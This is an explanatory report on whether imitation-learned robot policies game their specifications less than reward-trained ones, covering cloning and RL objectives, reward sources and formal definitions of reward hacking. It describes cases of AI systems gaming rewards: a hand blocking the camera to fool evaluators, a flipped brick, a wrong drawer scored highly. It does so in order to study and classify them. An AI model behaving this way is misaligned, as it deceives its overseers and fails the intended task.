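# Whether imitation-learned robot policies game their specifications less than reward-optimised ones

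## How robots learn from demonstrations and from rewards

In robot learning, a machine acquires a skill from data, whereas older robots follow a program that an engineer wrote by hand. It has two main methods. In imitation learning, a person performs the task, usually by steering the robot remotely, and a neural network learns to produce the same movements from the same camera images. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task itself, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm changes the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.

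A robot trained by reinforcement learning can score well without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking when the score is the reward that training maximises. People often argue that imitation avoids the problem, because a network that copies a person maximises no reward, so it has none to exploit. Whether this is right depends on what each method optimises, and one small task can show the difference.

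### One task and one policy

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm in a physics simulator the instruction "open the middle drawer". They counted an attempt as a success when the arm opened that drawer by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open, so the arm could also perform the right action on the wrong drawer.

The network that controls the arm is called a policy. It maps what the robot observes, and any instruction, to the robot's next action or actions. The policy is usually written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)$, the probability of action $a_t$ at time $t$ given the observation $o_t$ (camera images, often joint angles too) and the instruction $\ell$. Training changes only the network's weights, $\theta$. An action might be a small movement of the gripper and a command to open or close it. A trajectory, $\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_T)$,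 is the full record of what the robot observed and did in one complete attempt. A demonstration is a trajectory in which a person chose the actions, stored with its instruction. Ten seconds of drawer-opening at 20 actions a second gives 200 observation-action pairs, and fifty such demonstrations give 10,000.

### Copying the demonstrator

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats those pairs much as an image classifier treats pictures and their labels. Given the observation, the policy has to predict the demonstrator's action. With $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of demonstrations, the loss that training drives down is

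$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o_t,\,a_t,\,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)\big].$$

If the policy gives the person's action a probability of 0.9, the term for that pair is about 0.11, and if the probability is 0.1, the term is 2.3. Some developers instead use the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated actions. *Explicit Kinematic Guidance from Analytic Concepts for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives both forms.

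This formula has no term for whether the drawer moved or how far. Each pair from a recording in which the operator missed the handle twice before catching it counts as much as a pair from a clean recording. The task affects the loss only indirectly, through developers' choices about whom to record and which recordings to keep.

The average also covers only observations in $\mathcal{D}$, which come from states that the demonstrator visited. Suppose the cloned policy stops its gripper two centimetres to the left of the handle. If no operator ever did that, no term in the loss directly concerns what the policy should do next, and its next action may well take it further away. The monograph *Physical AI* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes how a small localisation error can grow in this way during a task. One remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, which runs the policy, collects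 the correct actions from a person for the states that the policy reached, and adds these examples to $\mathcal{D}$ without changing the loss function.

### Vision-language-action models

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers build them by adding an output for robot actions to a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web. A VLA takes in camera images, the written instruction and usually the robot's joint and gripper readings. It outputs an action chunk, a short run of future targets that the robot executes before querying the model again. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a survey and position paper, puts the typical chunk at half a second to two seconds of movement, with 10 to 50 targets per second.

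VLAs differ in how they produce the chunk, and *OGPO* (2026) lists the training losses that well-known models use. OpenVLA cuts each dimension of the movement into bins and predicts the bins one after another, like words in a sentence, so the loss above applies to it almost unchanged. Octo uses diffusion. Its network learns in training to remove noise from demonstrated chunks, and at run time it turns pure noise into a movement by removing noise repeatedly. The models $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, and *Qwen-VLA* (2026) gives the equations for it. Training mixes a demonstrated chunk $Y_0$ with random noise $Y_1$ to get $Y_s = (1-s)Y_0 + sY_1$ for some $s$ between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the direction $Y_1 - Y_0$. At run time, the model starts from noise at $s=1$ and follows the predicted direction backwards to $s=0$ in a few steps.

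This machinery is needed because people do the same task in different ways. If some operators approach the handle from above and others from the side, a network that minimises squared error tends to average the two and may reach for a point that nobody chose. Sampling from a learned distribution picks one approach or the other. The training target in all these formats is still the chunk that the demonstrator executed, so they are all behaviour cloning.

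Training usually starts with pretraining on pooled recordings from many robots. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, the largest such collections hold about a million episodes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models*, describe one of the standard collections, Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from 21 institutions and covers 527 skills. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to one robot, with its particular cameras and control rate, using tens to hundreds of further demonstrations. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (2026) reports cloning-based fine-tuning of six VLAs on LIBERO, a family of simulated manipulation tasks. On one LIBERO suite, five of the six reached 97 to 99% success with the full dataset and 31 to 94% with 50 demonstrations.

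Pretraining can involve more than action prediction. *Physical AI* writes the pretraining loss as a weighted sum with separate terms for actions, object states, progress, outcomes and language. Unlike a reward, the outcome term trains the network only to predict what will happen. A correct prediction that a drawer will stay shut lowers the loss just as well as a correct prediction that it will open, so the term doesn't push the arm towards opening the drawer.

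### Trial, score and update

Reinforcement learning puts a number, the reward $r_t$, where behaviour cloning has the demonstrator's action. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, state the goal in its standard form: find the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\rho_\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

Here $\rho_\pi$ is the distribution of trajectories that the policy itself produces. The objective therefore averages over the robot's own states, including those where the gripper is stranded to the left of the handle. This is the second large difference from cloning, besides the reward.

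The robot attempts the task many times, each attempt receives a reward, and the algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to make better-scoring actions more probable. This cycle repeats. In the simplest version for the drawer, the reward is 1 at the end of an attempt that opened it by 54 mm and 0 otherwise. Luo and colleagues' drawer policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts after supervised training alone, so its expected reward at the start of an attempt was about 0.17. A success exceeds that expectation by 0.83, and a failure falls short of it by 0.17. A state's value is the expected future reward from that state, and an action's advantage is the surplus or shortfall that follows it. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

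Two algorithms are common in work on robots. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) performs this update but caps the gain from moving an action's probability far from what it was when the robot collected the data. *Qwen-VLA* sets the cap at a 20% change in either direction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) runs several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's score with the group's average, so it does not need to learn a value function.

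A KL penalty is an addition to the objective, and developers can combine it with either algorithm. It charges the policy for moving its behaviour distribution away from a reference policy, typically the cloned one it started from. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) With a weight $\beta$ on the charge, the best policy has a known form, which Amin and colleagues give as

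$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\,\exp\!\big(A(o,a)/\beta\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage under the reference policy. To get a feel for it, treat a whole drawer attempt as a single choice between succeeding and failing. The rewards differ by 1, so the odds of success grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 2$ a success rate of 17% rises to about 25%, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to about 60%. An attempt that the reference policy would never make keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

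The formula uses only the reward to adjust how often the robot takes each action, so the result depends on how rewards are assigned. If pulling the upper drawer also earned a reward of 1, the same exponential factor would multiply the frequency of that mistake.

### Where the score comes from

In a simulator, the program can compute the score directly from the state of the simulated world. MuJoCo, the physics engine that Luo and colleagues used, tracks the position of every joint, so a rule can check whether the middle drawer has moved 54 mm and assign 1 or 0. Such a rule takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, but it checks only what its author wrote down. A rule that checks only the middle drawer would accept an attempt that also yanked the upper one open. On a physical robot, the program can't read the drawer's position directly unless someone fits the drawer with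 a sensor.

A person can supply the score instead. Amin and colleagues ran their robots on tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso, and labelled the outcome of each episode, which determined the reward. People could also take over mid-task to demonstrate a correction. Human judgement is closest to what the designers meant, but it is slow and expensive, and two people may disagree about whether a shirt is folded.

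The third source is a learned reward model, a neural network that scores a robot's execution from camera images and the instruction. In Luo and colleagues' set-up, one such model, Robometer, receives eight frames of the attempt and outputs a probability of success at the last frame. Another, RoboReward-8B, rates the attempt from 1 to 5, and Luo and colleagues rescale this rating to between 0 and 1. These models need neither a simulator nor a person present for each attempt, and they apply to any task that someone can film and describe. Their errors are harder to foresee than those of a written rule. For example, Robometer can score a pull on the upper drawer as highly as one on the middle drawer.

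Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed roughly 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour and found this trade-off throughout. When scores are easier to produce and more frequent, a high score is weaker evidence that the robot did the task. The fourth family in their scheme consists of signals that a policy or predictive model already computes about itself, such as its uncertainty. These are the easiest to obtain and the least closely connected to whether the drawer opened.

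### Cloning first, then a score

This report examines the claim that cloned policies game their specifications less than reward-optimised policies do, because the cloning loss contains no reward to increase. Experiments could settle whether they do, but the explanation could be wrong even if the comparison holds. For instance, a cloned policy might seem not to game its specification only because nobody has tested it in situations where its behaviour departs from the task.

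Developers commonly train the same network on both demonstrations and rewards, so the claim does not amount to advice about which method to choose. *Physical AI* describes training a VLA by pretraining, then behaviour cloning on demonstrations, then reinforcement fine-tuning on rewards, safety costs and feedback from a vision-language evaluator. *Z-1* (2026) follows the same order, fine-tuning the pretrained $\pi_{0.5}$ on public demonstrations of simulated kitchen tasks and then applying GRPO. The motive, according to Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) in *EXPO-FT*, is that pretrained policies consistently fall short of the reliability that real deployment requires.

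*Qwen-VLA* shows this sequence. Its developers first trained the action module on text and recorded movements without images, then trained the whole model on a mixture in which robot manipulation recordings made up about three quarters of the data. They then fine-tuned it on selected demonstrations, using chunks of 16 steps for manipulation. All the action training up to this point was imitation. Finally, they applied PPO in 128 parallel simulated environments, with a reward of 1 if the simulator registered the goal at the end of the episode and 0 otherwise. They used no learned reward model. They say they added this last stage because likelihood on demonstrations and success in execution can diverge, since the policy's own actions may carry it into states that the demonstrations never covered.

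This order is common but not universal. *Physical AI* advises against reinforcement learning where procedures are stable and demonstrations already cover them well, so cloning alone remains an option. Amin and colleagues instead introduce reward information during pretraining. Wan and colleagues note that developers also use scores outside reinforcement learning, to filter or reweight demonstrations before cloning and to rank candidate actions while the robot is running. A developer can then truthfully call the policy imitation-trained, in terms of its loss, even though they used a score to select the data it copied or the actions it carried out.

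## Telling specification gaming from shortcuts and covariate shift

Robots fail for many reasons, most of them unrelated to specification gaming. A gripper may slip, or a drawer may be heavier than any in the training data. A comparison of cloned and reward-trained policies needs a definition of gaming that excludes such failures.

The usual definition of specification gaming comes from *Specification gaming*, a 2020 post on DeepMind's website by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues. They define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One of their examples is a student who copies homework answers and so earns the mark without learning the material. A robot that drops the cup it should have carried hasn't gamed anything, because it has failed to achieve both the stated objective and the outcome its designer wanted.

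Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to a misspecified task rather than to a flaw in the reinforcement learning algorithm. They count the choice of training environment, as well as the reward, as part of the specification. The Go program AlphaGo also found an unexpected way to satisfy its objective when it played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, but its designers were happy with the move. Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective way to separate such welcome surprises from gaming, so someone has to say what they wanted before a behaviour can be called gaming.

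### The brick and the hand

Two early cases come from robots in simulation. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained an arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm made no progress with a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, because random movements almost never produce a stack. Popov and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for earlier stages: 0.125 when the fingers were close to the brick, and 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which they took as proof that the arm was holding it.

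In one version of the reward, the program measured from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues, who retell the case, say that the point was on the bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raises that face while the brick still rests on the table. (They describe the height as the reward for stacking, whereas in Popov and colleagues' own account it belonged to the grasping stage.)

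The same project produced a less famous case that didn't involve measurement error. The arm held the brick instead of stacking it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Each reward looked sensible on its own, but together they favoured holding on. An arm trained with only the stacking reward also left the bricks unstacked, but it earned nothing by doing so and had simply failed to learn the task.

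Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the written reward with a learned one. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network $\hat r$ learned to assign rewards that would explain those choices, on the assumption that the person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ with probability

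$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

If one clip's total reward is 1 higher than the other's, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person will choose it. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy to maximise the predicted reward, and the person kept comparing clips of the policy's latest behaviour.

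*Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post about the same research, describes a robot on a grasping task that moved its hand between the camera and the object. From the camera's position, this looked like a grasp. OpenAI's team addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to judge. The reward network may well have correctly predicted what the evaluators would approve of, but the evaluators misjudged the scene.

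### When two scores can disagree

In both cases the designers had one score in mind and the algorithm raised another. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total under a proxy, the measurable score that stands in for the intended outcome. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

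$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and increasing the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Whether the rewards are hackable depends heavily on which policies $\Pi$ contains. Suppose a robot that should open the middle drawer has just three policies: open the middle drawer, open the upper drawer, or do nothing. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, but a careless proxy gives them 1, 1 and 0. The proxy wrongly scores opening the upper drawer as high as opening the middle one, and higher than doing nothing. But it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward, so the rewards are unhackable on this set.

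The same two rewards become hackable if the robot can mix these behaviours. Suppose policy A opens the middle drawer in 20% of attempts and otherwise does nothing, while policy B opens the middle drawer in 15% of attempts and the upper one in 80%. A scores 0.20 under both rewards, and B scores 0.15 under the true reward and 0.95 under the proxy. Moving from A to B therefore raises the proxy reward by 0.75 but lowers the true reward by 0.05.

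Skalse and colleagues prove that this is true in general. In their first theorem, they show that if $\Pi$ contains an open set, any two reward functions that are non-trivial on $\Pi$ and unhackable with respect to each other are equivalent on it. A reward is trivial if it gives all the policies the same expected total, and two rewards are equivalent if they put the policies in the same order. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. So on such a $\Pi$, any non-trivial proxy that doesn't reproduce the true ranking exactly is hackable.

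The reason lies in how a policy earns reward. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a),$$

which is linear in the visit counts. Each reward function therefore has its own uphill direction in the space of visit counts. Unless the two directions agree, some small step goes uphill for one reward and downhill for the other, and an open set leaves room to take that step. Discarding bad policies doesn't help. The set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best achievable score still contains an open set, and so does the set of nearly deterministic ones.

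Finite sets of policies allow more unhackable rewards. In their second theorem, Skalse and colleagues originally claimed that, for any reward function and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, some non-trivial reward is unhackable with respect to that function and not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not lie on a single line. The original claim can fail for a set of two policies, whose visit counts always lie on a line. If the true reward favours one policy, a non-trivial proxy must favour either the same one, which makes it equivalent, or the other, which makes it hackable. The three drawer policies satisfy the added condition.

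These results cover environments with finitely many states and actions, so strictly speaking they don't apply to a robot with cameras and continuous movements. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable pair of rewards does not guarantee hacking, since training may never reach the policies on which the rewards disagree. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a definition under which almost every proxy is hackable is too restrictive to be useful. It asks for a definition that separates reasonable proxies from rewards that were never related to the goal, and for a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred.

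The definition of hackability doesn't mention training. It describes a relation between two scores over a set of policies, and that set can include both cloned and reward-trained policies. Pure cloning, however, doesn't search the set for policies with higher proxy scores. Skalse and colleagues list imitation learning among the possible alternatives to reward optimisation but don't test it.

### Failures that need no faulty score

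A policy can also go wrong when its objective is sound. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test environments in which the agent receives a reward while a hidden performance function measures what the designers want. If the two functions differ, the paper classes the problem as one of specification, which includes reward gaming. If they agree and the agent still does badly, the problem is one of robustness, which includes distributional shift, a change in conditions between training and use.

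Covariate shift, the version of this that matters most for cloning, is a difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy meets when it acts. The correct action for any given observation stays the same. The shift may come from outside the robot, as when someone moves it to another kitchen, or from the policy's own mistakes, which carry the arm to places where no operator took it.

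A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right action in the training data but does not determine it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word for the resulting decision rule, one that performs well on standard benchmarks and fails under more demanding conditions. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, give a formal version for robots. They divide everything that shapes an observation $x$ into relevant factors $u$, such as the instruction and the object's position, and irrelevant factors $v$, such as the camera's viewpoint. The correct action depends on $u$ alone. The policy has learned a shortcut if its action depends on $v$ as well:

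$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \neq \pi_\theta(y \mid u).$$

This can happen when the two kinds of factor are not independent in the training data ($p_{\text{train}}(u,v) \neq p_{\text{train}}(u)\,p_{\text{train}}(v)$). Suppose one laboratory recorded all the demonstrations of "open the middle drawer" with the camera on the left, and another recorded all the demonstrations of "open the upper drawer" with the camera on the right. A policy could then choose the drawer by the camera's position and ignore the instruction. On these recordings it would predict the operators' actions as well as a policy that followed the instruction, so the cloning loss would be the same for both.

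Shortcuts and covariate shift can occur separately. A policy that relies on all the right features can still fail in an unfamiliar position, and a policy that relies on a shortcut can work for years if the camera never moves. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* summarises a related problem from work by Langosco and colleagues, called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent earns high reward in its training environments but pursues an unintended objective once it is in use.

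### A narrow and a broad sense of gaming

Taken literally, Krakovna and colleagues' definition covers any behaviour that satisfies the stated objective but misses the intended outcome, however it came about, even if the policy never received a score in training. This is gaming in the broad sense. In the narrow sense, a policy games a score only if some process optimised the policy on that same score. The brick and hand examples qualify in the narrow sense. Reward hacking is gaming in the narrow sense where the score is a reward.

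The argument for imitation, that cloning has no reward to exploit, applies only to specification gaming in the narrow sense. A cloned policy may still game its specification in the broad sense by passing a badly designed test for the wrong reasons.

It seems better to reserve the narrow sense of specification gaming for scores of what the robot itself does, which excludes the cloning loss. The wording of the definition doesn't rule that loss out. Training does lower it, so a policy that chooses drawers by camera position could be said to have gamed it. But the mechanism is different, because the observations that enter the cloning loss are recorded before training starts and the policy can't add to them, whereas Popov and colleagues' arm could produce new ones. By flipping the brick, the arm reached a state in which the reward was wrong, and the algorithm then made flipping more frequent.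 If the narrow sense included the cloning loss, every shortcut in machine learning would count as gaming, and the original question would lose its content.

### Three questions to ask of a failure

Three questions help to classify an observed failure: whether it scores well on the stated objective, whether it grows as optimisation of that score continues, and whether it disappears in demonstrated states or appears only when somebody breaks one particular correlation.

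An investigator has to name the objective before asking whether a failure scores well, because the same behaviour can score well on one objective and badly on another. For a robot policy, the objective might be the cloning loss, a training reward or a benchmark's success rate.

It helps to watch the failure during optimisation because a search for higher scores will tend to find more of whatever the score wrongly rewards. Skalse and colleagues describe a typical pattern from earlier experiments, in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. They also report that Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies by hand for several environments, saw reward hacking in five of nine settings. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar when they gathered comparisons only at the start of training and went on optimising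 the resulting reward network. In this test, a program that picked the clip with the higher true reward replaced the human judges. Their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. In the normal procedure, fresh comparisons kept correcting the network.

To find where the failure occurs, a tester can start the robot from positions in the demonstrations and then change only one feature.

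| Type of failure | Scores well on the stated objective? | Grows as optimisation of that score continues? | Where does it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming in the narrow sense | Yes | Usually | Wherever the score is wrong, including familiar states |
| Reliance on a shortcut | Yes, while the correlation holds | It may, if the score can't separate the shortcut from the right feature | In otherwise familiar scenes, once one correlation breaks |
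| Covariate shift | No | No reason to expect it | Away from the demonstrated states |

### Four failures

The cloned policy described earlier, which stops its gripper to the left of the drawer handle and then drifts further away, shows covariate shift. The drawer stays shut, so any sensible measure of the task would give the attempt a low score. Further training on the demonstrations may make the initial error rarer, and it doesn't reward drifting. If someone puts the gripper back in front of the handle, the policy opens the drawer. A developer could confirm the diagnosis by adding corrections from the drifted positions to the training data, as DAgger does, and checking whether the failure becomes rarer.

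Causal confusion occurs when a cloned policy mistakes an effect of the demonstrator's action for its cause. A common example is a policy trained on recordings of driving that show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that brakes when the light is on predicts most of the driver's braking correctly, so it gets a low cloning loss. When the policy drives, nobody else presses the pedal, so the light stays off and the car doesn't stop.

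This failure scores very well on the loss but terribly on any measure of driving, so its score depends on which objective the investigator names. Longer training may even strengthen it, because the light predicts braking so well. Where the failure occurs is more informative. An investigator can take a recorded frame in which the driver is braking for a pedestrian and paint out only the light. If the predicted action changes from braking to driving on, the policy was relying on the light. The test involves no drift or unfamiliar street, so covariate shift alone can't explain the result.

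The third failure is a VLA that passes its benchmark although its actions don't depend on the instruction. This can happen if each scene in the benchmark always comes with the same task, because the image then reveals what to do. The right drawer does open in each successful trial, but the VLA lacks the ability that the benchmark was supposed to measure. It relies on a shortcut, and by the broad definition it also games the benchmark. By the narrow definition, it does so only if somebody used the benchmark score to train or select the policy. A tester can expose the shortcut by keeping the scene and changing the instruction. Xing and colleagues found this behaviour in $\pi_0$ after fine-tuning it on data in which each camera viewpoint came with its own instruction.

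Finally, a policy might open the upper drawer instead of the middle one and still get a high score from a learned reward model, as could happen in Luo and colleagues' drawer task. This is reward hacking if the mistake became more frequent as reinforcement learning raised the score. The robot may be in an ordinary position when it reaches for the wrong handle, so returning it to demonstrated states won't necessarily fix the mistake, but correcting the reward and retraining should.

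A single video of the wrong drawer opening doesn't establish any of this. A purely cloned policy can make the same mistake, perhaps because most of its demonstrations involved the upper drawer. The reward model may give that attempt a high score too, but the score played no part in producing it.

### Settling doubtful cases

The wrong drawer is hardest to classify when the cloned policy already made the mistake and fine-tuning then made it more common. Suppose a cloned policy opens the middle drawer in 17% of attempts and the upper one in 20%, and fails in the remaining 63%. A developer fine-tunes it with a KL penalty of weight $\beta = 0.5$ and a reward model that gives both drawers a reward of 1. The formula for the best policy under such a penalty multiplies both frequencies by $e^2$, about 7.4, before rescaling the total to 100%. The results are:

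| Outcome | After cloning | Fine-tuned on the faulty reward | Fine-tuned on a correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer | 17% | 37% | 60% |
| Upper drawer | 20% | 44% | 10% |
| Neither | 63% | 19% | 30% |

Fine-tuning on the faulty reward more than doubled the wrong-drawer rate, which looks like gaming in the narrow sense. It also more than doubled the success rate, so if the threshold that *Correlated Proxies* requires were the success rate before fine-tuning, this would not count as hacking. Both descriptions are accurate, and a study that reports only one of the two rates will mislead readers. The most useful evidence is the comparison between the last two columns, where the training runs start from the same cloned policy and differ only in the reward. It shows how much of the mistake came from the faulty reward and how much came from cloning.

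The same design works for a VLA that ignores its instruction and is then trained by reinforcement learning with benchmark success as the reward. If every scene still has only one task, that reward doesn't encourage the policy to start using the instruction, though it may not make the policy less sensitive to it either. Testers can swap the instruction at several points during training and record how often the behaviour changes as it should. If the policy was insensitive after cloning and stays equally so, it inherited the shortcut. If it becomes less sensitive as the reward rises, while a control run with varied instructions in each scene doesn't, then optimising the reward contributed to the loss of sensitivity.

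Shortcuts and covariate shift overlap for a different reason. Testing for a shortcut means breaking a correlation, which creates a combination that the training data didn't contain. Xing and colleagues, for example, trained policies in simulation on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own range of viewpoints and its own object positions. They then tested positions from one set with viewpoints from the other, and describe these tests as out-of-distribution even though the positions and viewpoints were each familiar. A sceptic could say that a policy that fails these tests merely copes badly with novelty.

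To help answer this, the tester can make a second change of similar size, such as changing the colour of the tablecloth, which never predicted the task, and compare its effect with that of moving the camera. A policy that fails after both changes, made separately, has a general problem with unfamiliar scenes. If it still works with the new tablecloth but, after the camera moves, performs the task that used to go with the new viewpoint, then it was using the viewpoint to choose its task. The kind of error matters as much as the failure rate, because there is no particular reason to expect an unfamiliar scene alone to make a policy perform a different task competently.

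## The argument that imitation avoids gaming, premise by premise

People who recommend imitation as a protection against gaming usually do so in a sentence or two. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) lists among its benefits "fewer unanticipated artifacts in the converged policy (a.k.a Reward hacking)" and cites a 1999 paper by Schaal. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) open the imitation chapter of their textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, by explaining that rewards are difficult to design and that optimisation can exploit them in ways nobody wanted. They suggest that an expert can sometimes demonstrate the task more easily or more safely. *Physical AI* gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which is easier to show than to specify.

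Other supporters are more guarded. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls demonstration a more natural way to specify nuanced preferences, but warns that imitation methods tend to be only as good as the demonstrator. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) presents learning from expert video as a way to reduce reward hacking, yet it still trains its agents on a score, replacing the hand-written reward with a rank correlation that stands for progress through the task.

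AI safety researchers also favour imitation over direct reinforcement to reduce specification gaming, according to CeSIA's textbook chapter *Learning from imitation*. They presume that a model trained on demonstrations will reach the objective in the way the expert intends, though CeSIA adds that this is not infallible. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano writes that a copying system is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", but he then argues that this isn't guaranteed.

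Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a much larger conclusion, that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a person. They are not concerned with errors like a robot opening the wrong drawer, but their argument also relies on imitation learners being trained to resemble people.

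### The premises

Put together from these sources, the argument has four premises:

1. Gaming needs a score of what the robot does, with errors that a policy can exploit.
2. It needs a search over behaviours, guided by that score.
3. Behaviour cloning scores no outcomes and tries out no behaviours.
4. The demonstrators did what the designers intended.

The conclusion is that a cloned policy games no more than its demonstrators do, which should be very little.

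Gaming in the narrow sense requires a faulty score and a search, almost by definition. Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy is hackable on a rich enough set of policies, so faulty scores are easy to come by. The argument therefore depends mainly on the premise that imitation involves no search.

It also depends on the unstated assumption that the policy copies its demonstrators closely. A policy that doesn't search for anything could still do something bad more often than its demonstrators if it copied them badly. Whether the demonstrators behave well matters only for the further step from "no more than the demonstrators" to "very little".

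The argument covers behaviour cloning but not imitation learning in general. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Gammelli and colleagues treat as the other main branch of imitation, infers a reward function from the demonstrations and then searches for a policy that maximises it. This brings back the score and the search that behaviour cloning avoids. CeSIA notes that many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, so the algorithm may infer a wrong one.

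### What a close copy guarantees

Let $P_D$ be the distribution of trajectories when the demonstrators control the robot, and $P_\pi$ the distribution when the policy does, with the same mix of starting positions and instructions. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of trajectories $E$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_\pi, P_D) = \sup_E \big|P_\pi(E) - P_D(E)\big|.$$

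If this distance is at most $\delta$, then for every outcome that the trajectory determines,

$$P_\pi(E) \le P_D(E) + \delta.$$

Suppose the demonstrators game the task in 1% of attempts and $\delta$ is 5%. The policy then games it in at most 6%. The designers don't have to define gaming in advance, because the inequality holds for every outcome, including ones they never thought of.

However, the guarantee is additive, so an outcome that no demonstrator produced can still have a probability of 5%. That may be acceptable if the outcome is a badly folded shirt, but Cohen and Hutter's conclusion requires much closer imitation, or some further reason why the remaining errors would not be catastrophic.

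A reward-trained policy gets the same guarantee if it stays equally close. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a KL divergence of 0.005 over whole trajectories ensures a $\delta$ of 5%. But reinforcement learning that stays this close to the cloned policy can raise the success rate by at most 5 percentage points, because total variation limits the change in the probability of any outcome, including success. Raising success on the drawer task from 17% to 60% requires a total variation of at least 0.43. The bound on gaming therefore loosens by at least as much as success improves.

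### How small errors add up

Developers can't get $\delta$ directly from the cloning loss on single actions, but they can estimate the probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator in states the demonstrator visited. This probability is $\varepsilon_t$ at step $t$, and its average over the $T$ steps of an attempt is $\varepsilon$.

Imagine the demonstrator and the policy starting from the same position, with the same chance events. They stay together until the first step at which their actions differ. Up to then the policy is on the demonstrator's path, so the chance that the first difference comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. Adding up the steps gives

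$$\delta \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = T\varepsilon.$$

A 15-second attempt at 20 actions per second has 300 steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the chance that the policy has left the demonstrated path by the end is at most 30%. If each step carried an independent chance of exactly 0.001, it would be 26%. The upper limit on gaming therefore rises from 1% to 31%, even though the policy agrees with the demonstrator on 99.9% of actions.

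A similar calculation gives the best-known result about cloning, which Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it for any task in which each step costs between 0 and 1. After leaving the path the policy may pay the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. If $C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a policy and $C(\pi_D)$ that of the demonstrator, then

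$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_D) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

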